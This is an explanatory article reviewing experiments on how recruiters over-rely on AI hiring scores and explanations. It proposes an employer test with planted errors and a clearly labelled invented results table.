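People chose evenly between White and non-White candidates without AI recommendations, but reproduced a moderately biased AI's bias almost exactly. Distrusting the AI didn't reliably prevent this, as people who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when extreme recommendations favoured non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis.

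Some participants first took an implicit association test, a reaction-time exercise often used in bias training. The test seemed to shift their choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but no single comparison was statistically significant. An employer shouldn't rely on such training to correct a biased recommender.

In the participants' defence, the four main candidates were equally qualified, so using the AI to break a tie didn't make any single shortlist worse. The bias is visible only across many cases, and each person saw just four. The Brookings commentary *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that people can't adequately find and correct AI bias, so rules that rely on human involvement fall short. The experiment supports this for a person looking at one list, but it doesn't rule out that someone with the totals for each group would notice the bias.

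Ana and Ben have the same two job-related paths, so they are a tie of this kind. A recruiter who reads both CVs and then sees scores of 0.90 and 0.55 will probably base the decision on the scores, but may sincerely describe it as their own.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues tested recommendations without explanations. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, added explanations and deliberate errors. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm's rating, from 0 to 100% suitable, appeared below each CV. It was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Six graduate students in occupational psychology had set the true ratings in advance.

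Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the rating. In the inaccurate cases, the bars were too negative as well. One chart showed English skills lowering the rating of an applicant whose CV described them as fluent. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV had a good chance of noticing the error.

People noticed that something was wrong when the algorithm was inaccurate. Their own ratings differed from its ratings by about 27 points, compared with 15 when it was accurate. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who didn't, even though they felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 compared with 2.58 out of 5). For accurate ratings, the charts made little difference.

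The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they found the effect in an exploratory analysis, so somebody should repeat the experiment before employers treat the result as settled. The experiment also used bar charts rather than paths. Only 40% of participants had recruiting experience, though taking that into account didn't change the main results. The errors were large and always in the same direction, which probably made them easier to spot than most real ones.

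Ana's case would be harder. In the experiment, the explanation contained mistakes that a reader could find by checking the CV. Everything on Ana's screen is true, so comparing the paths with her CV would only increase a recruiter's confidence, while the 0.35 points for her postcode would remain hidden.

### The case for explanations that slow people down

Schellingerhout and colleagues conclude something different from their own disappointing results, that designers should stop using explanations to persuade people that the model is right. They argue for "healthy friction" instead, meaning enough disagreement or effort to make people stop and think. A recruiter should see something that challenges their view, whether they favour Ben or Ana.

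Their design would list the strongest arguments for and against each match and highlight the relevant parts of the CV. Recruiters could select the points they wanted to consider, and the screen would separate fixed requirements from preferences. The arguments against matter because some participants mistook the five matches for the model's top five. They therefore read every argument as a point in favour, even though a heavily weighted feature could count against the match.

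The idea is sensible, but the 2024 study offers little evidence for it. Participants encountered more disagreement with the real weights than with the random ones, which could justify almost any choice. With the real weights, they made slightly fewer correct choices and took 330 seconds instead of 366, so the disagreement didn't slow them down. The researchers had not yet built or tested the interface they recommend.

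Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations were more valuable on difficult tasks and people over-relied on AI less often on easy ones. Hunsicker and colleagues cite studies in which explanations helped people recognise errors and others in which explanations led people to accept them. Their own results suggest that people correct a rating when it clashes with what they expected. A recruiter who hasn't yet read the CV has few expectations to compare a score with, so may be less likely to correct it.

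One way to create such expectations is to ask for a decision before showing the score. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* used this two-step method, which also lets researchers count how often people change their decision when the AI disagrees. Many participants spent little time on the explanation and didn't consider it in detail. A longer explanation is unlikely to achieve much if recruiters can scroll past it, so requiring them to record a decision first seems more promising.

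### A test an employer could run

An employer can't be sure from the published studies whether its own recruiters, working with its own vacancies and software, would decide better with the path in view. It can test this on closed or invented applications, so that no mistake affects a real applicant. The recruiters should know that they are taking part in a test and that some scores may be wrong, but not which ones. In the film survey, a general warning like this made people more suspicious but no more accurate.

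**Prepare cases with known answers.** Experienced payroll staff could independently judge whether each applicant deserves an interview, and the employer would keep only the cases on which they agree. The employer could also create cases as Castleman and colleagues did to test language models, by removing a required qualification from a suitable CV. They checked 80 of their CV pairs by hand and removed four with errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the summary at the top. The employer should also check its cases by hand and remove any with errors.

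**Plant different kinds of errors.** About a third of the scores should be wrong, and the errors should resemble those the audit has found or suspects:

- A false link, such as a bookkeeping path for someone who only sold bookkeeping software. The CV reveals this error.
- A wrong score beside true paths. For example, an applicant lacks a licence that the job requires but scores 0.90, and the screen shows two real skills.
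- A missing link, which gives a qualified applicant a low score because the parser overlooked a skill. Recruiters can catch this only if they open low-scoring applications.

The test should compare four screens: the CV alone, the CV with the score, the CV with the score and the real path, and the CV with the score and a random path. A program should choose the random path by chance from true paths that connect the applicant to the vacancy and have the same length as the real one. The random path also has to look different from the real one, since most people in the Maastricht study had trouble telling the two kinds of explanation apart.

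Each recruiter should use all four screens but see each applicant only once. The test should randomize which applicant appears on which screen, and in what order.

**Measure decisions and time.** The two most useful figures are:

catch rate = wrong scores the recruiter overruled ÷ wrong scores shown

false alarm rate = right scores the recruiter overruled ÷ right scores shown

The employer also needs to record how long the recruiter spends on each application, how much of that time goes on the CV, and whether the recruiter opens the CV. Employers already need to record overrides for legal reasons. Time and overrides are hard to interpret on their own, because a recruiter who quickly accepts every score could be efficient or careless. The employer can tell which by checking whether the recruiter caught the planted errors.

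Suppose 60 recruiters each judge six applicants per screen, two with wrong scores and four with right ones. That makes 360 decisions per screen. These results are invented:

| Screen | Wrong scores caught | Right scores overruled | Correct decisions | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV only | | | 252 of 360 (70%) | 150 seconds |
| CV and score | 48 of 120 (40%) | 24 of 240 (10%) | 264 of 360 (73%) | 120 seconds |
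| CV, score and real path | 36 of 120 (30%) | 12 of 240 (5%) | 264 of 360 (73%) | 95 seconds |
| CV, score and random path | 36 of 120 (30%) | 12 of 240 (5%) | 264 of 360 (73%) | 95 seconds |

Adding the real path saves 25 seconds and leaves the share of correct decisions unchanged. Recruiters who see the path overrule fewer scores, both right and wrong. They miss more errors but also reject fewer correct scores, and the two effects cancel out. If the software were wrong more often than in the test, the path would make decisions worse. The random path has the same effect, which means the recruiters are responding to the presence of a reason rather than its content.

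Even this test would be too small to prove that the path lowers the catch rate, because the difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12. To detect it reliably, the employer would need roughly 350 wrong scores per screen, or about 175 recruiters. About 80 wrong scores per screen would be enough to detect a fall from 40% to 20%. One recruiter's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the numbers needed should be somewhat higher. Few employers have that many recruiters, but a provider could run the test with several of its clients and let an independent auditor choose the cases.

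*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment, showed workers the AI's recommendation only after they had made a first choice. Without that first choice, nobody can tell whether the AI influenced a person who agrees with it. But asking for a first choice may itself change how people decide, so the employer should use its normal screen for the main test. It can then repeat the test with a first choice required. If recruiters catch more errors that way, the employer has a good reason to change its normal screen.

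**Finish with a short quiz.** For Ana, it could ask recruiters to answer yes, no or "you can't tell" to these statements:

1. Ana's application mentions a skill that the vacancy requires.
2. Bookkeeping contributed more to her score than anything else.
3. The screen shows everything that raised her score.
4. Ben lacks the skill or the experience shown for Ana.

Based on Ana's screen alone, the correct answer to the first question is yes, and the correct answer to the others is "you can't tell". Recruiters who answer yes to the third have misunderstood the display, even if they find it helpful. The employer could then add a line such as "Other factors also affected this score" and repeat the quiz with different recruiters to see whether the line helps.
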